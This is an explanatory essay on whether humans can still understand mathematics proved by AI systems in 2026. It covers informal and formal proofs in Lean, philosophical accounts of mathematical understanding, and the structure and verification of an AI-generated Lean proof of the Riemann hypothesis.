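# Can humans still understand mathematics discovered by AI, and what must mathematical culture preserve?

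## What changed in 2026, and why does it raise a question about understanding?

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement, step by step, from statements that mathematicians already accept. Mathematicians call a statement a theorem once it has a proof, and a conjecture while they only suspect it is true. Some conjectures stay open for a century or more. In 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems settled several of the most famous conjectures. These systems are built on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can write arguments, computer code and explanations. The systems produced proofs faster than mathematicians could read them, and one of the most important proofs came out only as computer code.

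### What a proof is for

The sums 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 suggest that adding consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, always gives a perfect square. A computer could confirm this for the first billion sums and mathematicians would still not call it a theorem, since the next sum might fail. A proof has to cover every case. A three-by-three square of nine dots becomes four by four when you add three dots along the right side, three along the top and one in the corner. That makes seven new dots, and seven is the next odd number. Squares of any size grow in the same way, because a square with n dots on each side needs n + n + 1 new ones, and 2n + 1 is always the next odd number.

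Anyone who follows this argument becomes certain of the pattern, learns why it holds and gains a method to try elsewhere. The same reasoning, applied to layers around a cube instead of a square, shows that 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 64, which is four cubed. Certainty can come without the reason or the method, so it helps to distinguish verification from understanding. Verification means establishing that a proof is correct, whether or not anyone grasps why the theorem is true. Understanding means being able to explain why a result holds, rebuild its proof, vary it and use its ideas elsewhere, though philosophers dispute the details.

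### Informal and formal proofs

The argument with the dots is an informal proof, which means it is written in ordinary mathematical prose for human readers and leaves out routine steps. Nearly all proofs in journals and textbooks are informal. How much an author may omit depends on the audience, and referees fill the gaps from experience.

A formal proof is written in a logical language, in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a person could in theory check the proof by hand, but it has so many steps that mathematicians use software called a proof assistant. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Lean has a shared library, Mathlib, of nearly 300,000 theorems that authors can cite instead of proving them again.

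The home page of Lean displays a proof that shows how little a reader may get to see. Slightly reworded, it runs:

```
example (x y : Int) (h1 : 27 ≤ 11*x + 13*y) (h2 : 11*x + 13*y ≤ 45)
    (h3 : -10 ≤ 7*x - 9*y) (h4 : 7*x - 9*y ≤ 4) : False := by
  grind
```

The first two lines state that there are no whole numbers x and y for which 11x + 13y lies between 27 and 45 and 7x − 9y lies between −10 and 4. In the code, this is expressed as a contradiction (`False`) that follows from assuming such numbers exist. The last line is the entire proof. The command `grind` automatically searches for a sequence of logical steps, and Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks each step. If Lean accepts the file without an error, the statement is true.

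The code doesn't show why this is true, but a little algebra does. Nine times the first expression plus thirteen times the second equals 190x, and the four bounds put that total between 113 and 457, so x must be 1 or 2. Seven times the first minus eleven times the second equals 190y, and y must also be 1 or 2. That leaves four pairs, and each narrowly violates one of the bounds. The pair (1, 1) makes the first expression 24 and (2, 2) makes it 48; (1, 2) makes the second expression −11 and (2, 1) makes it 5. The bounds enclose a small tilted region that happens to fit between four neighbouring grid points.

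Lean also guarantees only the statement in the code, so somebody has to check that it matches the theorem people care about. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the number theorist Kevin Buzzard on the Xena blog, gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The coded version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though it would reject any attempted proof. An expert spots this mistake at once, but such mistakes are harder to find when the statement is long. One AI-written formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions before the theorem can be stated.

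Formalization, the translation of an informal proof into a formal one, was slow manual work until recently. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years by Hales's count. Hales describes autoformalization, in which AI does the translating, as a practical reality since 2026. In September of that year, Anthropic, which makes the LLM Claude, announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had generated in 11 days. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), the code follows a 1995 exposition of the proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. Specialists already understood that argument, so they mainly gained verification.

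Formalization can also deepen understanding if people do it themselves. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) uses autoformalization to check quickly that a theorem is correct. But he thinks human-led formalization to Mathlib's standard yields perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem, because it forces a person to look for the best way to state it and the most efficient way to prove it. If he is right, this understanding comes from doing the work that autoformalization saves.

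### The four-color theorem

Long before LLMs, mathematicians had to decide what to make of a proof they could not fully read. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken at the University of Illinois proved the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color the regions of any flat map so that no two regions with a common border share a color.

A person can follow Appel and Haken's strategy. If some maps needed five colors, one of them would be the smallest. Appel and Haken listed 1,834 arrangements of neighboring regions and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one. Then they showed, for each arrangement, that a map containing it cannot be the smallest, because one can replace the arrangement with something simpler, color the simpler map with four colors, and use that coloring to get a four-coloring of the original. So no map needs five colors.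 Checking the arrangements one by one took more than a thousand hours of computer time, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

Not everyone accepted this as a proof. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can go through it themselves, and that this one was not. Later work dealt with the doubts about correctness. In 1996 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof on the same plan, which reduced the number of arrangements from 1,834 to 633. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Rocq, a proof assistant then called Coq, which removed the need to trust the special-purpose programs. The formal proof still worked through hundreds of cases and gave no short reason why four colors suffice.

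Still, Appel and Haken understood their proof in one important sense. They had devised the plan and could explain why it would succeed if every case held. They left only the checking of the cases to the computer.

### The results of 2026

Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* places the turning point around the middle of May 2026, when it became clear that AI could solve some of the hardest open problems. The main results came in this order:

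- On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture that, among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only barely faster than n.
- On 1 August the company released OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with solutions or substantial progress on ten problems that, as Quartz reported, had each been open for ten years or more.
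- On 8 September came OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), with a proof that the equations of fluid motion, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, can break down in finite time.
- On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, around 45% of them with some Lean code.
- On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), had held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve.
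- On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which gives the best possible control over how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value.
- On 23 November, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, which implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a square table of numbers grows faster than any polynomial in the table's size, although the similar-looking determinant is easy.

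After the October release, formalization specialists Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI had become remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally.

The speed of these results matters as much as the fame of the problems. OpenAI said the computation that found all ten August solutions cost roughly $2,000. The manuscript presenting them has 249 pages, and a specialist can take weeks to read a hard research paper closely. The Navier–Stokes question had been open for about 90 years, and the model took 88 hours to produce its solution, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). The newspaper reported that mathematicians were divided between excitement and worry that such systems would weaken human understanding.

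The results also reached readers in very different forms. Outside mathematicians checked the unit-distance disproof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. People at OpenAI prepared the manuscripts for the ten August results together with the model. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) pointed out that there was no paper for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge posted a four-page note, and the proof itself was 17 million lines of Lean.

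### Finding a proof without understanding it

For most of the history of mathematics, nobody could find a long proof without understanding much of it. The discoverer had to choose each step, see what it achieved and notice when an approach was failing. The discoverer's understanding might be patchy or badly explained, but when a new theorem appeared, there was at least one person whom others could ask how the argument worked. This was true even of the four-color theorem, which Appel and Haken proved with the help of a computer.

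An LLM and a proof assistant together can produce a correct proof without that person. The model writes candidate steps, the proof assistant rejects the faulty ones, and the steps that remain are correct even if no one has followed them. In the summer of 2026, Alpöge himself and a collaborator obtained an LLM-written proof that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down under a smooth outside force. They verified it in Lean on 22 August, then worked around the clock to understand it and make it readable. When they released it in September, the collaborator apologized for the state of the write-up.

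The whole profession saw the same order of events with the Riemann hypothesis. The day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct, and its signatories added that they looked forward to work that would help explain the proof's new ideas. Torres (2026) records in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the journalist Konstantin Kakaes had expected that if the code passed, mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

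Human expertise still plays a part in discovery. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Kakaes observed that the Riemann proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the knowledge of the mathematician who guided the model. But someone who guides a search may not be able to explain what it finds, and many of the October manuscripts had no such guide. When OpenAI published its August results, it said it hoped mathematicians would engage deeply with them and bring the ideas behind them to life. The discoverer of a theorem used to do most of this work in the course of finding it. Now someone has to do it afterwards, when the theorem is already certain and the credit for finding it has gone elsewhere. People may not always be able to do this work, and too few of them may have a reason to.

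## What does it mean to understand a proof?

In 1946 the philosopher Max Black asked whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. Each domino covers two neighboring squares. 31 dominoes can't cover the board, and a person can come to believe this in at least four different ways.

### Trusting, verifying, following and understanding

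Anyone who accepts a theorem because it is in print believes it on trust. Mathematicians do this every day with results outside their own field, and they can end up doing much the same with theorems verified by Lean. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, admits in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) to believing what Lean has verified, and calls this "basically an appeal to authority".

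A computer can verify the theorem by exhaustive search. The program puts a domino on the first empty square, pointing right or down, then moves to the next empty square. When neither direction fits, it goes back and changes an earlier placement. If it runs out of options without covering the board, no covering exists. Whoever wrote and ran the program has verified the theorem but may have no idea why it is true.

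Blind search quickly takes a lot of computation. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) reports that for a 20 × 20 board with its corners cut off, a standard solver called Kissat produces a proof with over 65 million clauses, each a short either-or statement. A better search order would not solve this problem. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) notes that proofs of this theorem that use only resolution, the basic inference rule of such solvers, must grow exponentially as the board gets larger.

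A person can follow Shmuel Winograd's proof line by line. A domino is upright if it joins two rows and flat if it lies within one. The top row has seven squares, and flat dominoes cover an even number of them, so an odd number of upright dominoes must extend into the second row. The second row has eight squares. Dominoes from above cover an odd number of these and flat ones cover an even number, so an odd number of upright dominoes must extend into the third row. The same happens at all seven boundaries between rows, and the sum of seven odd numbers is odd, so the number of upright dominoes is odd. The same reasoning applied to columns shows that the number of flat dominoes is also odd. The total must therefore be even, but covering the board takes 31 dominoes, so it cannot be done.

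A reader can find every step of a proof easy and be convinced, yet still feel slightly cheated. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described this feeling in 1908, in a passage that *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) quotes. He thought most people want to know why the steps come in one order rather than another, and do not believe they have understood the proof if the order seems arbitrary.

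Opposite corners of a chessboard have the same color, so the cut board has 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each color, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each, which this board doesn't have. The argument is just as short for the 20 × 20 board, and it works for any two missing squares of the same color.

### Thurston on what mathematicians produce

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He thought mathematicians misdescribed their work when they measured it in theorems. He observed that people who are new to computers may print out the first 10,000 primes, then realize that they wanted to understand something about primes rather than have a list of them.

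There are 2,016 ways to remove two squares from a chessboard. A computer could list them all and mark which 1,024 of the resulting boards dominoes can cover and which 992 they can't. The list would be complete and correct, but anyone who studied it would soon ask what the 992 have in common. The answer, that both missing squares have the same color, is worth more than the list.

Thurston's evidence came largely from two episodes in his own career. As a young man he proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He wrote them up in the usual terse style for readers who shared his background, but few did. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field and graduate students had stopped entering it, although Thurston believed plenty of good questions remained.

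Thurston took a different approach when he turned to three-dimensional spaces. He sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, explained the background at length, and did not rush to publish every theorem he could prove. Many people gained a working understanding of the subject, and some found other proofs of his main theorem. Thurston concluded that mathematicians had wanted most of all to learn his ways of thinking.

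Thurston's essay is an account of his own career, which he had reason to defend. The year before, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had complained that the proof of that main theorem was never fully published. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget this. In their reply, *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn argued that understanding comes on many levels and that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about generalizing from his own experience to the needs of others.

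Thurston noted that experts quickly came to believe Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. That version had a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired in 1994. The experts had understood a great deal about the proof before there was a correct version to verify, so understanding can come before verification, though it doesn't replace it.

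Thurston also left understanding undefined. He called it an individual and internal matter, and illustrated it with the many ways a mathematician can think of a derivative, such as the slope of a tangent, a speed, or what a curve looks like under an ever stronger microscope. This rings true to people who have learned calculus, but it gives an outsider little basis for judging someone's claim to understand a proof.

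### Understanding as a set of abilities

Jeremy Avigad, a philosopher and logician, proposes that a theory of understanding needs to describe only abilities that an outsider can observe. If someone asks what you mean when you say that a student understands complex analysis, you will probably list the problems the student can solve and the kinds of reasoning the student can carry out. On this account, knowledge consists of the definitions, theorems and proofs that people have at a given moment, and understanding is what enables them to use these and add to them.

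A person who knows the color idea can answer the chessboard question for boards of other sizes and for hundreds of other pairs of missing squares, while a person who has only the output of the search can answer it for one pair on one board. Someone who has memorized the rule "same color, no covering" could pass for a person who understands until asked about a board with four missing squares.

Abilities also let us compare the two human proofs without asking which feels better. Winograd's argument is stronger than it looks. If we keep track of which rows and columns have lost a square, it also shows that no tiling exists when any two squares of the same color are removed. If four squares of the same color are removed, the color argument still rules out a tiling, because 32 squares of one color and 28 of the other remain. Winograd's counting shows only that the number of dominoes must be even,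 which doesn't rule out a tiling because the board needs 30. The color argument therefore goes further, although Winograd's proof also explains something.

Counting right answers is not an adequate measure of understanding, however. A standard algorithm can quickly decide whether dominoes can cover a board, no matter how many squares are missing. Someone who runs it can answer more questions than someone who has only the color idea, but may be unable to explain any of the answers. Avigad can respond that giving reasons, finding proofs and noticing analogies are abilities too. That seems right, but then somebody has to decide which abilities count, and he accepts that talk of understanding a concept is vague and depends on context.

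He also sets aside the question of what has the abilities, which could be a student, a neural network or a whole community of mathematicians. This makes the account easy to apply to groups. But an LLM with the right abilities would also understand a proof, so the account can't by itself show why people should understand it.

### Proofs that explain

Philosophers have long distinguished proofs that explain a result from proofs that only establish it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008), Aristotle separated demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact". Both are logically sound, but only the second gives the reason the result is true.

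In 1978 the philosopher Mark Steiner tried to state the difference exactly. He suggested that an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of something in the theorem, and that we can see the result change as that property changes. The color argument does well by this standard. If we put one missing corner back and remove a square next to it instead, the board has lost one square of each color. The argument no longer applies, and the theorem fails because dominoes can now cover the board. A closed path can visit all 64 squares, always moving to a neighbor. Colors alternate along the path, so removing one square of each color leaves stretches with an even number of squares, which dominoes can cover end to end. A search of the original board would not show which changes make the theorem fail.

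The theorem doesn't mention color, though, and would be equally true of a blank board. The proof depends on the squares of a grid falling into two classes, with neighbors always in different classes. It's hard to see how Steiner could have picked out this property as the characteristic one before somebody found the proof. *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof* reports that his theory has lost most of its following, and also questions the assumption that a mathematical explanation has to be a proof.

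The contrast itself has survived, and it isn't confined to puzzles. Avigad gives the example of 5 and 13, each a sum of two squares (4 + 1 and 9 + 4), whose product, 65, is again a sum of two squares (64 + 1). This always happens. One proof multiplies everything out and rearranges the terms until

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Every step is school algebra, but the result stays mysterious. The other proof treats a² + b² as the norm, or squared size, of the complex number a + bi. The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so the theorem follows at once. A reader who has seen this can guess that numbers of the form a² + 2b² behave the same way, with √−2 in place of i, and they do. For example, 3 = 1² + 2·1² and 11 = 3² + 2·1², and their product is 33 = 5² + 2·2².

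An explanation can also be good even when a better one exists. Suppose we remove the two neighbors of one corner of a full chessboard, then two squares of the corner's own color elsewhere. No domino can cover the corner, but counting colors doesn't reveal the problem, because 30 squares of each color remain. By a theorem that Philip Hall published in 1935, a domino tiling is impossible exactly when some group of squares of one color has fewer neighbors than members. On Black's board, 32 squares of one color have only 30 neighbors among them, and on the new board the corner has none. The philosopher Philip Kitcher held that explanations unify by bringing many facts under few patterns of argument. By that standard, Hall's theorem explains more than the color count does.

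### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

So far the exhaustive search has counted as a proof, if an unhelpful one. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026), would set the bar higher. Their argument, which they direct at the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, goes roughly like this:

1. A proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem that does not rest on anyone's word. In principle, you can go back and check it by yourself.
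2. To check it by yourself you have to be able to grasp it, so a proof must be intelligible.
3. Mathematicians build up trust in a proof through a long public process of looking for mistakes, so a proof must also be shareable, with ideas that experts can pass on and discuss.
4. A computer can check a formal proof that nobody finds intelligible.

So a formal proof that nobody has understood doesn't do what mathematicians need a proof to do, even if the theorem is true.

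The first premise describes an ideal, and De Toffoli and Duede grant that mathematicians in practice trust one another outside their own areas. The argument depends most on the second premise, which is also the most doubtful. A patient person could check every branch of the chessboard search by hand, relying on nobody, and never notice the colors. Checking a proof yourself requires grasping each step but not the whole, as Poincaré's dissatisfied reader shows. Nobody has the patience to check 17 million lines of Lean, but "in principle" was supposed to set such limits aside.

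The third premise is a fair account of the history. But De Toffoli herself had stressed in *Proofs for a Price* (2024) that people can make mistakes when they check proofs and need help checking them.

Proof also has a well-established definition that does not involve readers. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago: a proof is a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by the rule that A, together with "A implies B", gives B. A chessboard search written out in this form is as much a proof as the color argument.

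Duede and Davey argue in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that Appel and Haken gained mathematical knowledge from their four-color program because it automated human forms of reasoning. They think the unaided output of an LLM gives no such knowledge, but that applying a transparent proof checker to that output can supply it.

De Toffoli and Duede therefore make a better case about what a bare formal proof lacks than about what to call such a proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) calls this lack an "understanding debt". In the Riemann hypothesis case, the truth is settled, but nobody can apply the method to other problems until someone understands why it works. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines that a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have learned that the theorem was true,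 but they would still have had to discover everything that made Wiles's proof important.

A formal proof of a theorem may not show that the human argument associated with it is correct. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) gives a faulty proof that there is no largest prime. It claims that if there were one, multiplying all the whole numbers up to it and adding one would produce a new prime. But starting from 5, this gives 121, which is 11 × 11. Lean can still certify that there is no largest prime, because the theorem is true, but this doesn't repair the argument. Similarly, someone could state the chessboard theorem in Lean and let an automatic command try every placement. Lean would accept the proof without checking the color argument.

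Even a formalization that starts from a human proof can look very different from it. DeDeo and Duede compare the human and Lean proofs of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result in additive combinatorics. The paper containing the human proof has 17 labeled statements, while the Lean version has at least 910 declarations (separately named definitions and lemmas). Someone who has only the code must work out which few of these contain the main ideas.

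### Tests for a person and for a community

Someone who claims to understand a proof should be able to explain, rebuild, vary and reuse it, and each of these abilities suggests a question:

- Can they give the reason to a colleague without the text in front of them, and answer questions about it?
- Can they reconstruct the proof from its main idea, say what each large step is for, and catch a false step that someone has slipped in?
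- Can they predict, before doing any calculation, what happens when the assumptions change? On the chessboard this means knowing that four missing squares of one color are fatal, and also that equal numbers of each color guarantee nothing once four squares are gone.
- Can they solve a different problem with the idea? A knight cannot start in one corner of a full chessboard, visit every square once and finish in the opposite corner, because it changes color with each of its 63 moves and the two corners match.

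One harder version of the last question is whether 27 bricks measuring 1 × 2 × 4 can fill a 6 × 6 × 6 box. Coloring the small cubes alternately doesn't help, since there are 108 of each color. But if the box is colored in alternating 2 × 2 × 2 blocks, there are 112 small cubes of one color and 104 of the other. Every brick takes four of each, so the bricks cannot fill the box. Someone who thinks of this coloring has understood more than the chessboard proof contains.

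In *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, Lehalle (2026) proposes that authors mark the weak links in their proofs, where the result could be made stronger, and the strong links, which other theories could use. A reader who can find these links without the author's help has done much of what the last two tests require.

A community can understand a proof that none of its members understands completely. Thurston held that mathematical knowledge lives in people's minds and in "the social fabric of the community", with written documents in a supporting role. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) quotes him as writing in 2012 that mathematics "only exists in a living community of mathematicians that spreads understanding". At a workshop in 1980, he could convey parts of his proof about three-dimensional spaces to topologists in two minutes, while specialists in analysis needed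 an hour. For other parts, the reverse was true.

To judge whether a community understands a proof, we can ask whether every major part has people who would pass the individual tests, and whether somebody can explain how the parts fit together. We can also ask whether a newcomer can learn the proof from people other than its discoverer, and whether others have simplified it, found a second proof or used its ideas to prove something new. Published papers alone don't ensure that a community understands a proof. Thurston's results on foliations were in the journals, but by 1994 he thought that few mathematicians understood anything close to what people in the field had once known.

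Understanding a proof also takes time. Thurston's notes circulated for years before many people worked through the harder sections, so when a proof is only weeks old, the better evidence is whether more people can answer such questions now than when it came out.

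## Have mathematicians understood the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

Two weeks after the release of the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could describe its plan and name the branches of number theory it uses. The main written accounts still relied on the computer code for the hardest part.

### What the hypothesis says

There are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, predicts about 78,628, an error of 130. Below ten billion, the error is about 3,100 out of 455 million primes. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 for one million and 100,000 for ten billion.

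Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and which mathematicians extend to every complex number s except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, all its other zeros have real part ½, so they lie on one vertical line in the complex plane, the critical line. Each of these zeros adds a wave to the count of primes up to x, and the larger the zero's real part, the faster the wave grows. The wave from a zero on the line grows roughly like the square root of x. A single zero with real part 0.8 would eventually shift the count by something like x^0.8.

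The generalized Riemann hypothesis covers primes grouped by remainder. For example, every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. Below one million, 39,175 primes leave 1 and 39,322 leave 3. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) shows how a function related to the zeta function, 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, tracks this split by giving each term a sign that depends on its remainder. Functions of this kind are called Dirichlet L-functions. Under the generalized hypothesis, their nontrivial zeros also lie on the critical line, which keeps the groups of primes nearly equal in size.

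Mathematicians had long used both the Riemann hypothesis and the generalized Riemann hypothesis as assumptions. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, mentions hundreds of results that hold if the Riemann hypothesis is true. A fast test for primes that Gary Miller published in 1976 was guaranteed to be correct only if the generalized hypothesis held. Verifying the proof was enough to make results like these unconditional, so mathematicians gained a good deal before anyone could explain the proof.

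### A proof in code, checked within a day

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released 175,187 files of Lean code along with his four-page note. An online map of the code, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that two of the files contain the whole claim. One states the generalized theorems, and the other derives them, along with the Riemann hypothesis itself, from results in the remaining 175,185.

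Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. In Torres's summary, they are whether the statement in Lean means the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematical language, whether the files compile, whether they prove that statement, and whether Lean accepts the proof only because of a bug in its kernel.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check because it was already in Mathlib and experts had reviewed it. It is only a few lines long, whereas stating the classification of finite simple groups takes thousands. Andrew Sutherland at MIT compiled all the files on the day of the release. Sutherland (2026) also reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted the whole proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another checker, con-leche,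 took just over three minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities point out that con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, relative to set theory.

Their certificate of 21 November names only the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland's checks cover all five theorems in the release, including the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo got the same result. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) presents this result and includes scripts so that others can repeat the checks. Both men used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run their checks, but the checking programs determined the result.

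None of this required anyone to follow the argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

Alpöge didn't fully know either. He had steered the search toward a combination of two ideas he had seen work in a simplified setting, but he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The last pieces came together on the Sunday before the release. He admitted he had little mastery of one of the main subjects, and warned that where Claude was the expert, he was paraphrasing a machine-written summary that might make no sense. He said he would do his best to understand the argument and write it up properly.

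According to his note, Alpöge also produced a written version for his own amusement, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. He looked at Theorem 1 and found that it began with the observation that a real number other than ½ is either larger or smaller than ½. Page counts like this measure how much routine detail a machine writes out, not how long a good explanation would have to be.

### The plan of the proof

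The clearest outline is an interactive atlas by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026). It divides the argument into one hard estimate and two easier steps that turn the estimate into the theorem.

The estimate concerns a weighted count of primes. Each number n up to y that is a power of a prime p contributes log p × (y/n − 1), where log is the natural logarithm. When y is 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the total is 9.1145. The smooth formula y log y − (1 + γ)y + log 2π, where γ is about 0.577, gives an approximation of 9.0916, so the gap is about 0.023. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, the gap is at most about 0.046 times the square root of y, or about 0.15 when y is 10.

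A zero to the right of the critical line would add a wave to this gap, and the wave would eventually outgrow the square root. Because the wave rises as well as falls, the count would at some point be too high. The proof therefore needs only an upper bound on the count. It is enough for this bound to hold on long stretches from Y to Y^(3/2), such as 10,000 to one million, if they occur arbitrarily far out.

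The upper bound in the proof is x^(½ + 9ε), where ε can be as small as we like. A zero with real part 0.6 would produce a wave that grows like x^0.6. If we take ε = 0.01, the bound grows like x^0.59, so the wave would eventually exceed it. No such zero can exist, and the same reasoning rules out any real part above ½. Zeros also come in pairs that mirror each other across the critical line, so a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, which is impossible. All the zeros must therefore lie on the critical line.

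The real argument puts the ceiling on a combination of several such counts. The weights are positive, so a wave from one count can't cancel the same wave in another. A number theorist can still follow this half of the proof without opening the code. Arguments that use a one-sided bound in this way go back to Edmund Landau, more than a century ago. Lean has also checked this half separately, with the ceiling as an explicit assumption.

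The difficulty is in proving the ceiling. Alpöge says the argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov devised around 1969 for a related problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To prove a ceiling on the number of solutions to an equation, Stepanov built an extra polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions.

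Repeated zeros are easy to recognize in polynomials because the derivative is also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivative, which for decades was an obstacle to using Stepanov's method on the original problem. According to Alpöge, Claude instead used a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another with a different kind of symmetry. Each lift partly takes the place of a repeated zero, and the chain needs about √x lifts to handle primes up to x, or about a thousand when x is one million.

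That explains what the lifts replace, but not why a chain of that length should produce the ceiling. For that, the proof uses Galois representations, which encode the symmetries of solutions to equations, and bounds from Iwasawa theory, a branch of number theory. Here Naskręcki's atlas refers readers to particular lines of Lean. Checkers accepted these pieces as part of the complete proof, but the atlas project has checked only some of them individually.

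It isn't yet clear how much of the proof is new. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in March 2026 that solving such a problem would probably take new mathematics or a link between previously unconnected fields. Zador cites this prediction in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* and reports that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, likens Claude's approach to the brute-force search of the chess computer Deep Blue. The comparison understates the importance of Stepanov's idea, which organizes the search, and of Alpöge's part in choosing it. It seems the proof is better described as a new connection between known areas. If that is right, experts already understand many of its parts, and the main task is to understand how they fit together.

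### Shorter versions and human accounts

Alpöge expected others to simplify the argument, and they soon did. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems under the name *grh-lean*. It has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and a edition of about 300,000 lines meant to be readable. Rubinstein found that the compact edition passed every check, including those by six different kernels.

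The readable edition is four times as long as the compact one. A shorter file has less repetition, but it may also compress several ideas into a line that only a computer can unpack. Even so, the rewrite shows that most of the 17 million lines came from how Claude had written the proof and were not needed to prove the theorem. It also gives people a realistic chance of finding the important steps.

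Rubinstein began a prose account even sooner. He had a 164-page draft on 21 November, the day after the release, and a 265-page version a day later. Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini wrote it at his direction. AI systems can write such a draft before anyone understands the proof, and Rubinstein presents it as an aid to studying the argument. It covers only the zeta function, in the style of classical number theory, and works through the simplest case in full.

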